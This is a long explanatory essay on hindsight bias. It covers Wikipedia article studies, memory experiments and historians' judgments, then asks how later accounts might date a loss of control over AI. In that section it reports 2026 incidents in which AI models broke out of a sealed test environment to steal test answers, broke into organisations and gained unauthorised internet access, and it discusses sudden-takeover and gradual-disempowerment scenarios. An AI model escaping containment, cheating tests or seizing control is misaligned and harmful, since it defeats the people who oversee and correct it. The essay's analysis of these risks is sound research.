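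Real curves also jump and level off. Suppose an outcome's probability is 40% until a vote in parliament raises it to 99% overnight. Multiplying the earlier odds by 1.96 raises 40% only to 57%, so in hindsight the outcome still seems settled on the day of the vote. If the probability had instead been 92% for three years before the vote, the same multiplier would raise it to just under 96% for that whole period. The outcome would then seem settled from the start of the three years, even though people at the time saw no change in the odds and still gave the other side about one chance in twelve.

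## How the bias enters written histories and passes to their readers

Most people know about past disasters only from what others have written. If writers who know the outcome make it look more inevitable than it was, readers may pick up that impression along with the facts. To test this, researchers need to compare texts written before the outcome with texts written after it. Few histories have a version from before the outcome, but many Wikipedia articles do, because Wikipedia keeps a copy of an article every time somebody edits it.

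### Wikipedia articles before and after an event

Von der Beck and four colleagues, led by the psychologist Aileen Oeberst, used these copies in a study published in 2018. They chose 33 events of six kinds: elections, official decisions, personal decisions, sports events, scientific discoveries and disasters. They included Russia's 2008 presidential election, the evidence for the Higgs boson and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. For each event, they took three versions of a German Wikipedia article: the last before the event, the first to report it, and the one online eight weeks later.

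Ten raters read all 99 versions and judged, on a five-point scale, how strongly each one suggested that a particular event was likely to happen. By this measure, articles about five of the six kinds of event showed no hindsight bias, because the later versions suggested the event no more strongly than the earlier ones. Articles about disasters did show the bias, but only after eight weeks. The first versions to report a disaster suggested it no more strongly than the versions from before it happened. This delay fits causal model theory, since explanations of an outcome take longer to appear than news of it.

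The team also used software to count words such as "hence", "always" and "should", which they took as signs of a hindsight perspective. Across all kinds of event, these words rose from 3.15% of the text beforehand to 3.49% eight weeks afterwards, or about one extra word in every 300. The raters' judgments are better evidence, because this rise was barely significant and the count included tentative words such as "maybe", which writers should presumably use less often when an outcome seems certain.

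Only six of the 33 events were disasters, however, and each had to involve something that already had an article, such as a power station. The raters could also have been biased by hindsight themselves, because they read what had happened in the later versions. But they also read the outcomes in the later versions of articles about elections and sports events, and their ratings of those articles did not rise.

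*Wikipedia outperforms individuals when it comes to hindsight bias* (Oeberst, von der Beck and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem more directly. The researchers asked one group of people about a state election before and after the result, and had others rate versions of the Wikipedia article about it. The first group showed hindsight bias, but the article did not, even after the researchers allowed for the raters' own bias. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure support for the absence of an effect, substantially favoured no bias in the article. But the study covered only one election, and the 2018 study had already found no bias for elections, among other events.

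### How accurate facts can make a biased article

Eight weeks after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, the article about the plant had become highly suggestive of an accident. This was mainly because editors had added facts that were known before the disaster but missing from the article, such as the risks of that type of reactor.

Wikipedia's rules don't easily prevent this. Editors must use reliable sources, add no original research and write from a neutral point of view, and a calm, well-sourced sentence about reactor risks meets all three requirements. The neutrality rule also requires them to include every significant viewpoint, but editors who all know about the disaster may not notice that the reasons for expecting no accident are missing.

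Comparing versions alone can't show whether such additions make an article worse. The risks were real, and an article that left them out may have been too reassuring. But the reactors had operated for decades with the same risks and without such a disaster. A reader who learns about the risks but not about those decades will probably think the disaster was more likely than the risks alone justify.

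This kind of bias is hard to find by searching for telltale phrases. The raters in the 2018 study also counted wording such as "It was not surprising that", which was rare in every version and no more common after the event. News articles may be more explicit. Annotators working on *BAIT* identified passages likely to cause hindsight bias in 11 of 50 English news articles. Before they settled their differences, the two annotators agreed more on which articles contained such a passage than they did for any of the other eight biases, but they agreed least on which words were responsible. Six language models given the same task tended to miss hindsight bias, finding it in 7.5 articles on average.

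Oeberst's team suggested that disasters are different because people feel a strong need to explain events that are unexpected and harmful. Wikipedia's rules might keep unsupported opinions about an election or a royal wedding out of an article, but after a disaster editors can usually find plenty of published causes to cite. The 2018 study did not test this explanation. *What Determines Hindsight Bias in Written Work?* (Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst, 2023) reports one field study and three experiments on the wider question of what makes such texts biased.

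Having many authors doesn't seem to solve the problem. Disasters attract unusually large numbers of editors, but many of them start work on an article only after the event, so they do all their reading on the subject with the outcome in mind.

### From the writer to the text

A Wikipedia article doesn't reveal what its editors believed, so the team also had 176 people write articles in a laboratory about a fictitious dam in the Spanish Pyrenees. Everyone read the same eleven short newspaper reports. Some were reassuring, such as one on the dam's modern construction, and others were worrying, such as one on protests over its safety. About half the participants also learned that the dam had collapsed in 1993 and flooded nearby villages.

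The participants then received detailed instructions on Wikipedia's rules and had 35 to 40 minutes to write a Wikipedia-style article, either alone or in groups of three. Finally, they rated how likely, inevitable and foreseeable the collapse had been. Those who knew about the collapse tried to ignore that knowledge when giving their ratings.

People who knew about the collapse could not ignore it, and they gave higher ratings on all three questions. In a pilot study with 56 other people, the same material had raised the estimated probability of the collapse from about 6% to about 16%.

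The articles differed as well. Three raters, who did not know which group had written each article, scored them from 1 to 5 for how strongly they suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. Articles by people who knew about the collapse averaged 2.49 and the others 1.92, a fairly large difference of about three quarters of the typical spread between articles. But 2.49 is below the scale's midpoint of 3, so on the whole these writers had not presented the collapse as inevitable. The word count that had risen slightly in real Wikipedia articles did not differ between the two groups.

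Writing in a group made the articles neither more nor less biased. Earlier experiments, in which small groups discussed an event and agreed on a judgment, had found at least as much hindsight bias in groups as in individuals. Collaboration can cancel out errors that differ between authors, but it is unlikely to remove one they all share.

The team concluded that the writers' own bias had entered their articles. Their evidence was that people whose articles received higher scores also tended to think the collapse had been more likely and more inevitable, though not more foreseeable. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because knowing about the collapse raised both the article scores and the personal ratings. The two would therefore be related across the whole sample even if the most biased people did not write the most biased articles. Participants also gave their ratings after writing,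 and writing an explanation may have strengthened their beliefs.

The researchers decided at random who would know the outcome, so the experiment does show that knowing it changed what people wrote. Some of the difference in ratings may still have come from the raters knowing the outcome themselves, since an article about a dam that collapsed will normally mention the collapse.

The bias may also be stronger in real life than in the laboratory. All the participants had read the reports before they heard about the collapse, whereas someone who starts writing because of a disaster reads everything knowing that it happened.

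### From the text to the reader

The team tested how a biased article affects readers by using a real Wikipedia article about the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric power station in Siberia, where an accident killed 75 people in August 2009. None of the 135 participants had heard of the accident. One group of 53 read only general information about the station. A second group of 44 also read a short statement that the accident had happened and what had caused it. The remaining 38 read the Wikipedia article as it stood eight weeks after the accident, a version that raters had found highly suggestive of the accident.

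Ratings of how likely, inevitable and foreseeable the accident had been rose from the first group to the second and from the second to the third. Comparing the last two groups shows that the article clearly made the accident seem more inevitable than knowing the outcome alone did, by 0.62 of a standard deviation. The increases in the likelihood and foreseeability ratings were smaller and could have been due to chance.

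The participants who "knew" about the accident had learned of it minutes earlier, and nobody gave ratings both before and after reading the article. The published abstract nevertheless describes the result as an effect on people who already knew about the event and had developed a hindsight bias. The article also contained much more information than the short statement, and no group read an equally detailed but balanced article, so the experiment can't show whether the slant or the extra detail made the difference.

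Two later experiments addressed both problems by using the Fukushima disaster, which participants already knew about. In *Cultural Interpretations of Global Information?* (2017), von der Beck and three colleagues had 446 people in six countries read either the last version of a Wikipedia article from before the disaster or the version from eight weeks after it. They then repeated the experiment with 59 Americans and 85 Vietnamese, this time giving the Vietnamese a translation.

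The table shows whether the biased article raised each rating. For the Siberian accident, its readers are compared with people who knew the outcome but had not read the article. For Fukushima, they are compared with people who read the earlier version.

| Readers | More likely? | More inevitable? | More foreseeable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian accident | Possibly | Yes | No clear change |
| Fukushima, six countries | Yes | No | Yes |
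| Fukushima, Americans | Yes | No clear change | Yes |
| Fukushima, Vietnamese | No | No | No |

Biased articles therefore seem to affect readers, but not always in the same way. The middle column measures creeping determinism, and only the Siberian accident produced a clear effect there. People who had followed the news from Fukushima may already have settled on an explanation, so the article would have influenced them less. The American result does not rule out an effect. The average inevitability rating rose from 3.04 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and with so few people, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance.

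The researchers had expected the article to have more influence on holistic thinkers, who look for causes in a whole situation and are comfortable with contradictions. These people showed more hindsight bias in general, but the article did not affect them more than it affected others, so the Vietnamese result remains unexplained. Von der Beck suggests that an article written for Western readers may have been less persuasive in Vietnam, or that people living closer to Japan had already thought more about the disaster.

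In *What Drives Increases in Hindsight Impressions After the Reception of Biased Media* (2021), Meuer, von der Beck and colleagues tested which features of a text strengthen the bias. They had 190 people learn about an event from several short news items and, a week later, read one of several summaries designed to separate the effects of repeating known information, presenting it more coherently and adding something new. They found that repetition and new information each strengthened readers' impressions of the event in hindsight. They had expected coherence to matter too, but did not report the same support for it.

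Repetition is never a good reason to change an estimate, because someone who reads the same facts twice has no more evidence than before. News coverage of a disaster is highly repetitive, so the disaster may seem more and more inevitable to people for weeks after they last learned anything about its causes.

### When people have only a guess

People often start writing about a disaster before anyone knows what happened. Von der Beck's studies of guesses suggest that starting early doesn't protect them from hindsight bias, at least when they try to remember what they used to think.

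The first study began about ten days after flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014. Its 432 participants, recruited through German universities, divided 100% among four possible explanations: a technical failure, deliberate damage, a hijacking that ended in a crash, and a hijacking that ended in a safe landing. Only 100 of them took part again a year later. By then investigators had gathered some information and the press had discussed several theories, but nobody had found the aircraft or established what had happened to it.

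The researchers asked 42 of the returning participants what they now believed. On average, this group had given technical failure 20% in 2014 and now gave it 50%. The other 58 had to recall their original answers. They had given technical failure 21% but remembered giving it 41%. They had given a hijacking with a safe landing 27% but remembered giving it 12%. As hope of finding survivors faded, they seem to have forgotten how seriously they had once taken that possibility.

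Von der Beck describes this as hindsight bias in its most extreme form, because the recalled answers did not differ significantly from the other group's current beliefs. But the two figures, 41% and 50%, were still nine points apart, and the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. The 77% drop-out is another reason for caution, because those who came back may have been more interested in the case, even though they resembled the rest in age, sex and knowledge of it.

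A laboratory experiment with 94 people avoided most of these difficulties. They first read an article about a ferry that had gone missing in the Philippines, which pointed towards a technical failure. About four days later, some read a second article saying that the ferry was still missing but had most likely been overloaded, while others read that searchers had found the wreck and that overloading was the cause. Both groups then recalled the probability they had first given to overloading, and afterwards stated their current view.

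| Second article | People | First estimate | Recalled estimate | Current view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overloading was the likely cause | 29 | 26% | 42% | 68% |
| Overloading was the confirmed cause | 31 | 31% | 46% | 85% |

The recalled figures lie between the first estimates and the current views, so people seem to have allowed somewhat for what they had learned since, but not enough. The distortion was about the same whether they had a likely explanation or a confirmed one. It was also similar for the 20 most certain people in the second group and the 21 least certain in the first, who gave overloading an average of 59%.

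This shows that a guess can distort memory, but not that guesses always distort it as much as facts do. With about 30 people in each group, an ordinary test has only an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The "confirmed" group also remained unsure, since 85% is well short of certainty.

Both studies measured memory distortion but not impressions of inevitability. For MH370, the researchers could not find a sensible way to ask about these impressions. Von der Beck thinks guesses may not affect them at all, because an outcome that is still uncertain can hardly seem inevitable. People who only suspect the cause of a disaster may therefore exaggerate how long they have suspected it without thinking the disaster was bound to happen.

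This still matters for written accounts, because historians rely on witnesses. An official who began in the autumn to suspect a technical failure may sincerely tell an interviewer that it had seemed the likeliest explanation since March. If investigators later confirm the suspicion, the official's testimony will look like evidence of foresight.

### Impressions that take time to form

Hindsight bias doesn't always appear as soon as people learn the outcome. Von der Beck describes a study by Bryant and Brockway (1997) of the criminal trial of O. J. Simpson, the American football star whom a jury acquitted of murder in 1995. Bryant and Brockway asked people about the likely verdict beforehand, asked them two days after the trial how likely an acquittal had been, and found no hindsight bias. A week later, the same people thought an acquittal had been significantly more likely all along. Bryant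 and Brockway concluded that the distortion "was only partial at first and required time to develop fully".

The delay has several possible causes. The verdict surprised many people, who may have needed time to find an explanation for it. They may also have forgotten their earlier estimates, or the intense news coverage may have changed their minds, which would fit the effect of repetition that Meuer and colleagues found. Bryant and Brockway did not measure how much of the coverage their participants followed, so their study can't distinguish between these possibilities.

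The Wikipedia articles on disasters showed a similar delay, with no rise in hindsight bias in the first versions after the event and a clear rise eight weeks later. The mechanism may be different, since an article, unlike a memory, changes only when someone edits it. But in both cases, accounts collected immediately after the event would have contained less hindsight bias than later ones.

Disasters don't always produce hindsight bias in individuals either. Verplanken and Pieters (1988) compared estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear accident from before and after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They found the reverse of hindsight bias, as people said they would never have expected such an accident. The psychologist Hal Arkes disputed this conclusion. To von der Beck's knowledge, theirs was the only study of hindsight bias with judgments from both before and after a real accident.

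### From encyclopedia articles to histories

Von der Beck thinks her findings should extend beyond Wikipedia. She expects newspapers and broadcasters to show the same bias, arguing that they have weaker rules on neutrality and have to explain events briefly. She also warns historians to guard against the bias, since their work always starts from hindsight.

The results for elections and other ordinary events may be the least likely to carry over from Wikipedia to historians' work. Wikipedia may avoid bias in these cases because it forbids original research and personal interpretation, but historians have no such rule. Interpretation is a large part of their work, and readers expect a history of an election to explain why one side won, whereas an encyclopedia article about a parliament or party can simply report the result.

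Historians also have advantages that Wikipedia's editors often lack. They may spend years reading letters and minutes by people who didn't know what would happen, and their colleagues publish rival interpretations. These advantages could make a careful history less biased than an encyclopedia article about the same disaster. Comparing their bias would be difficult, because a history of a disaster has no version from before it happened. Researchers would need some other standard for how likely the disaster had looked beforehand.

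The effects on readers are also hard to generalize to books. Participants read one article and gave their ratings straight afterwards, whereas someone interested in a disaster might read several accounts over many years. The bias could weaken if those accounts disagree, or strengthen if they repeat the same few causes. None of the reader experiments in von der Beck's dissertation measured when participants thought the accident had become inevitable, so they can't show how far an account would move that date.

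Those experiments also didn't follow the bias from a writer to a reader. The people who read about Siberia and Fukushima read real Wikipedia articles, not the ones that participants had written about the dam. Historians usually read earlier histories before writing their own, so each could add a little to the bias passed on by earlier ones. Researchers could test this by giving the first writer a full set of documents and each later writer only the account before theirs. If the outcome seemed more inevitable with every retelling, the newest history of a disaster could be the most biased, even if its author was as careful as the first historian.

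## How later accounts might date a loss of control over AI

Nobody has dated a loss of control over AI, so any prediction of how later accounts would date one is an inference. The evidence comes from studies of students who read about a colonial war, people who watched animated car crashes and people who wrote about a dam collapse. None of these studies dealt with AI or followed a process that took years. But people recorded a good deal about AI in 2026 without knowing how things would end, and we can work out how a writer who knew the outcome might use the same facts.

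### Six facts from 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, build some of the most capable AI models. Six facts about them come from the second half of 2026:

- On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. They had broken out of a sealed test environment to steal the answers to a test. Anthropic then looked for similar cases and discovered that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*.
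- On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI research.
- In early September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He also judged current models to be low-risk, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #81* (2026).
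- From 20 September to 1 October OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. These dates come from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.
- On 28 September OpenAI delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).
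- On 24 November Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed that their strongest unreleased models could be safely released. Some insiders thought the problem fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Even these dates are uncertain. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, puts the research model's internet access on 2 September. Either OpenAI took 18 days to pause its training, or the date is a misprint for 20 September. A later writer would probably find an 18-day delay easy to believe if they knew that people had lost control, but might assume a misprint if they knew that all had gone well.

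### The same facts with two endings

Two hypothetical historians are writing in 2040. In the first historian's world, AI systems that run much of the economy have been acting against people's interests since 2034, and nobody can correct, stop or replace them. In the second's, people still can. Both historians know the six facts, and each might read them as follows.

| Fact | If people lost control | If people kept control |
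|---|---|---|
| Break-ins from April, discovered after July | The first escapes, which went unnoticed for months | The scare that made companies search their systems |
| Staff letter | Insiders knew, and their employers carried on | The beginning of an agreement to slow down |
| Hubinger's estimate | An admission by the person responsible | A frank warning that people heeded |
| OpenAI's pause | Eleven days, and then training resumed | A company stopping its own most advanced work |
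| Delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | A gesture affecting a single model | Safety staff holding back a product |
| Staff fears in November | The models were already beyond control | An open debate while there was time to act |

Neither historian would have to invent anything. The pause, for example, involved a failure of containment, a successful stop and a decision to start again. The first historian would emphasize the restart and the second the stop. Someone writing in December 2026 has no good reason to treat either as the main point.

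Later accounts might also use only part of Hubinger's view, depending on the outcome. If people lost control, accounts would have reason to quote his figure of more than 10%, along with his remark, which appears in The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". They might omit his view that current models are low-risk, or cite it as a sign of complacency. If people kept control, accounts might cite that view as good judgment. He held both views at the time, and they are compatible because the low-risk view was about present models and the figure was about the next ten years.

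Fischhoff's students did much the same with the Gurkha war, though the two outcomes did not always shift their ratings equally. Being told of a British victory made the officers' sharp reverses seem much more relevant, while being told of a Gurkha victory hardly changed that rating. Later accounts may treat the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in a similarly uneven way, as an important episode in a story about safeguards that worked but a footnote in a story about safeguards that failed. Researchers could test this now by giving people the six facts with one of the two endings or with none, and asking how much each fact mattered.

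A fact that explains keeping control and losing it equally well can't show that either was likely. Stronger evidence would have to differ between the two outcomes. In October 2026, according to KSL, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. If OpenAI repaired those and few others remained, keeping control was more likely than if the evaluators had found only a few of many. The finding alone doesn't settle which was true, though an investigation after a disaster might.

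Creeping determinism would affect the second historian too. If people keep control, their success may later look inevitable, much as the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis can seem, in hindsight, to have been certain from early on. Warnings would then seem exaggerated. Messer wrote in *The death of humanity* (October 2026) that the death of humanity "is not coming". If all is well in 2040, a reader might conclude that Messer, unlike Hubinger, had understood the situation.

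Suppose one forecaster gives a loss of control within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If it happens, the result favours the first forecaster by ten to one, but if it doesn't, the result favours the second by only 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 to one. Ten years without a loss of control would therefore be almost no evidence that the lower estimate was better, though they would be good evidence against a forecaster who had given it a 90% chance.

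### What would pull the date earlier

A historian who knows that people lost control will look for the cause, but every cause has earlier causes, and this method provides no point at which to stop. In September 2026 The Next Web used events from its coverage of Anthropic to trace a gap between the company's warnings and its conduct. In January the chief executive issued a warning, in February the company abandoned a safety commitment, in April a model escaped from a controlled environment, and in June a White House order forced two models offline. A historian of a later disaster could treat this sequence as the start of a causal chain, then extend the chain back to the competition that made the February decision attractive.

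Each event in a chain can lead to the next without the first making the last inevitable. In a hypothetical chain of five events, each makes the next 80% likely, and the last can't happen any other way. After the first event, the chance of the last is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Even after the fourth, it is only 80%. Someone looking back sees that all five events happened and that each explains the next well, and may date the outcome from the first.

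Later accounts might also choose an early date based on a famous warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 100 million views within days, while what it called a nearly identical resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. A historian who starts with the best-known warning will choose September 2026, while one who looks for the first will go back at least to May 2023, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risk. A warning is evidence of what somebody foresaw, but it doesn't establish that it was too late to act.

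Journalists and researchers have also supplied labels that would suit a later account. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, published in Time magazine, the AI researcher Bengio (2026) described recent cybersecurity incidents as a "real-world preview" of losing control. Six days later the magazine published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026). If people later lose control, these titles could be read as evidence from the time that September 2026 was the decisive month. They would fit equally well in a history of how people came to their senses that autumn. Bengio's word "preview" also implies that control had not yet been lost.

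Hindsight would probably lead later accounts to misdate a slow loss of control by more months than a fast one.

### What would pull it later

Later accounts might date a loss of control to a dramatic event, because such events have firm dates, even if control was lost earlier. Suppose that in 2034 the AI systems running several national power grids ignore an order to shut down, and cities lose electricity for a week. People would remember that week, and many would say it was when humans lost control. But if the operators who could have run the grids by hand had all left by 2031, the point of no return may have come three years earlier. Few people would remember the last operator's retirement, and the companies might have no record that it mattered.

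People who might be to blame have reasons to prefer certain dates. In November, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that AI companies were facing new lawsuits over loss of control. They also described a public statement, with more than 1,000 signatories, about the risks Anthropic was taking. It appeared the day before the company first sold shares to the public. If something much worse happens, lawyers will argue about what the companies knew and when they could still have acted.

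A company could defend itself with a late date, arguing that its systems remained under control until a sudden failure nobody could have predicted, and pointing to the tests they had passed until then. A very early date would also work as a defence. The company could argue that the outcome had been unavoidable since rival companies began to race, so its own decisions made no difference. The Next Web described a version of this belief in September 2026, writing that nobody involved thought they could stop alone, because stopping would leave the most advanced work to whoever worried least.

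So we can't assume that self-protection always pushes the date later. It seems more likely to make the outcome look unavoidable from an early date but foreseeable only from a later one. Disappointed supporters of Leipzig's Olympic bid described their defeat in roughly this way. If a company persuaded people of both dates, they would conclude that it never knew of the danger while it could still have prevented it.

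Accusers have to show that the danger was foreseeable early and that the outcome remained avoidable until late, so that the accused had time to act and didn't. In November 2026 Anthropic told Mills that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". After a loss of control, an accuser could quote this as evidence that the company believed it still had a choice. So the accounts most hostile to the companies may not be the ones that date the point of no return earliest.

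### Sudden takeover and gradual loss of influence

These pressures would work differently depending on how people lost control. In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize power through a recognisable act, such as disabling the people and machines that could shut them down. Writers would agree on the day of the act and might find little else to dispute. But the last chance to prevent the takeover may have passed long before that day, as Kokotajlo warned, so the first error to check for is a date that is too late.

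In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could irreversibly lose control without any AI system planning a takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions need people's cooperation less, and people lose influence over them. A change in one area can also speed up changes in others. For example, companies that earn more from AI can spend more on persuading governments to remove rules that slow its adoption.

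If control is lost gradually, later accounts are more likely to date the loss too early, because no dramatic event fixes the date. One historian might choose the year in which AI first did most office work, another the year in which governments came to collect more tax from AI companies than from wages, and a third the year in which an elected government tried to reverse the process and failed. The first two are milestones, and only the third involves evidence that people could no longer change course, though even that failure might have been due to poor planning.

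The kind of ending would also change which facts from 2026 seemed relevant. A history of a sudden takeover would probably begin with the break-ins and the research model's internet access, which a history of gradual disempowerment might hardly mention. The latter might instead feature Anthropic's share sale of 19 November, which raised more than $81 billion, on the grounds that any later decision to slow down would have to satisfy shareholders. In 2026 the sale was mainly a financial story. Like Fischhoff's passage about the Gurkhas, the record of 2026 is consistent with more than two endings, and at least two of them could be described as "people lost control".

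Kokotajlo's looser definition of a point of no return depends on who still has influence, which makes it even harder to give a gradual loss a single date. By the autumn of 2026, engineers who wanted to slow down may have had little say in their companies' plans, but the White House had forced two models offline in June. If both descriptions are right, the engineers' point of no return could have passed while the government's was still years away.

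### What forecasters had written down

Dated forecasts make it possible to check any later claim that everyone in the mid-2020s knew how fast AI would advance. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

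Some forecasts were far off. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. Mills reported that by late November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

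Todd recalls getting this wrong because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend. He often forecast something in between. By the end of 2025 he had corrected this, and his forecasts became more accurate. His explanation is a hindsight judgment, but he made the forecasts before he knew the outcomes. The forecasts show that a well-informed person who took rapid progress seriously still expected much less than what happened.

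A few people had expected it. Todd estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that described especially rapid progress. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made one of the few correct predictions about mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A historian could make the advance look obvious by quoting only Schmidt, or unforeseeable by quoting only Marcus. Todd's comparison is more useful than either quote because it includes several groups, although he chose the forecasts after learning the results.

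These forecasts concern what AI can do, not whether people can control it. Someone could have expected rapid progress with good safeguards, or slow progress that still ended in disaster. The forecasts therefore contradict a claim that everyone foresaw the speed of progress, but are only partial evidence against a claim that everyone foresaw a loss of control. To test the second claim, historians would need dated estimates of the probability of losing control. Hubinger's figure comes close, but it is for human extinction, and historians could only study a loss of control that people survived. It is also one person's view, and The Next Web noted that plenty of serious researchers put the risk far lower, some at effectively zero.

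Forecasts made at the time cannot establish when an outcome became unavoidable. If most people expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, they probably also overestimated how long they had to prepare, so the point of no return could have come earlier than almost anyone believed.

### Why an early date may still be right

A historian's date for the loss of control can be correct even if knowing the outcome biased the historian. The bias is a reason to give the historian's impression less weight, but it isn't evidence about the AI systems or what people could have done. Documents and test results may still support an early date.

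The definition also gives some reason to expect an early date, since a point of no return may come long before any visible harm. A historian who dates both to the same day is claiming that some available action would have worked until the harm became visible. That claim needs as much support as the claim that it was already too late ten years earlier.

The break-ins of 2026 are a small example of people correctly moving a date back. In June, nobody outside the affected systems could have said that Claude models had already broken into three organisations. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to look, and the search found break-ins from as early as April. Dismissing April as a product of hindsight would have been wrong, because the earlier date came from better information about the past.

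Finding when something began is easier than finding when it became unavoidable. Anthropic could look for evidence that a model had accessed the internet, but no log records the moment after which every remaining plan would have failed. To support an early point of no return, a historian would have to list the actions still open to people on that date and explain why each would have failed. Someone who claims that the point of no return had passed by the end of 2026, for instance, would have to explain why further government orders like the one in June could not have changed the result, or why no government would have issued them in time.

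The size of the bias also limits how much it can explain. In Fischhoff's first experiment, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the same held here, a historian who says that a loss of control was 80% likely by a certain date should perhaps have said 67%, and one who says 99% should have said 98%. Nobody knows whether the bias would be this large for a catastrophe, but a correction of this size would barely change a well-supported early date. It would weaken a claim that the loss was already more likely than not much more.

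### The cost of correcting too much

Readers who know about creeping determinism might move every early date later to be safe, which could be dangerous. Suppose one country lost control in 2034, and the true point of no return was 2031, when its last manual operators left. A historian wary of exaggerating puts the point of no return at 2033. A second country, following the same path two years behind, reads this account and plans to protect its own operators' jobs from 2034, but its last operators will have left in 2033.

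A date that is too early does different harm. If the historian had written 2029 instead, the second country might have wasted some money by protecting the jobs sooner than necessary. But if its leaders read the account after their own equivalent of 2029, they might conclude that they were too late and not try. Which error does more harm therefore depends partly on whether readers have already passed their own equivalent of the date when they learn it.

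People accused of negligence could also misuse the research by dismissing every criticism as hindsight. That defence is fair when a critic claims that a vague signal was obvious, but it is weak when a written warning described the failure, reached the right person and proposed something that would have worked. An inquiry that accepted it in every case would find nobody responsible.

It would also be a mistake to call a warning from 2026 hindsight bias, because Hubinger could not have been influenced by an outcome that hadn't happened. His estimate may be wrong for other reasons, and people who already suspect a disaster may misremember how long they have suspected it, but a dated forecast has to be judged on the evidence available when he made it.

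### Announcing that control has already gone

Some accounts come close to announcing a loss of control before anyone has shown that it has happened. The headline of a November 2026 ChinaTechNews article, *We're At The 'Uncontrollability Point'*, placed that point in the present. In the interview the article covers, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said that people at the leading companies believed AI might take over its own development within three to 12 months. He wanted a red line drawn now, which would make little sense if nobody could still enforce one.

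Mills gives more substantial grounds for alarm. Her sources described unreleased models as difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. This is evidence of a serious problem with particular models, but it doesn't establish that people in general can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. People repeatedly stopped such systems in 2026, at least for a time. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a two-week pause in part of the company's training and said that its largest planned run remained on hold. The company stopped work on its most capable models again in September.

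These pauses are evidence against the claim that people had lost control by then. They don't rule out that the point of no return had passed, because a company might be able to stop its models on any given day and still have no realistic way to avoid building more dangerous ones. Kokotajlo's example of a superhuman system still in isolation illustrates the same distinction. Someone who thinks it was already too late in 2026 can therefore accept that every pause worked, but they are forecasting that everything people might try next will fail, and they should attach a probability to that forecast.

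Such a forecast could also help cause what it describes. Suppose that in 2027 officials become convinced that control is already lost, and they close the teams that test whether models can escape. If people then lose control because nobody found the next weakness, a historian may find a headline from November 2026 and credit its author with dating the loss correctly.

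## Warnings, alternative outcomes and other attempts to correct a person's judgment

A historian writing about a disaster can't unlearn how it ended and can only allow for that knowledge. Psychologists have tested several ways of helping people do this, the simplest of which is to warn them.

### Warnings and appeals to try harder

In *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, Fischhoff (1976) gave 109 paid volunteers in Oregon 27 general-knowledge questions with the correct answers already circled. He asked them how probable they would have thought each answer if nobody had told them it was right. One group received only these instructions. He also urged a second group to work as hard as they could, and told a third about the bias and how to avoid it.

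| Group | People | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the answers (from an earlier experiment) | 68 | 52.6% |
| Told the answers | 39 | 62.2% |
| Told the answers and urged to work hard | 34 | 61.8% |
| Told the answers and warned about the bias | 36 | 63.1% |

Neither the appeal nor the warning made any real difference, though the warning was thorough. It included an example in which people had overestimated their own knowledge by ten percentage points, along with advice to check for forgotten reasons to favour the wrong answer and not to overcorrect.

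Fischhoff's explanation was that people fit a new fact into everything else they know so quickly that they don't notice. To follow a warning, they would have to undo a change they don't know they made. He compared such warnings to telling jurors to ignore evidence they should not have heard, which earlier research suggested jurors can't do.

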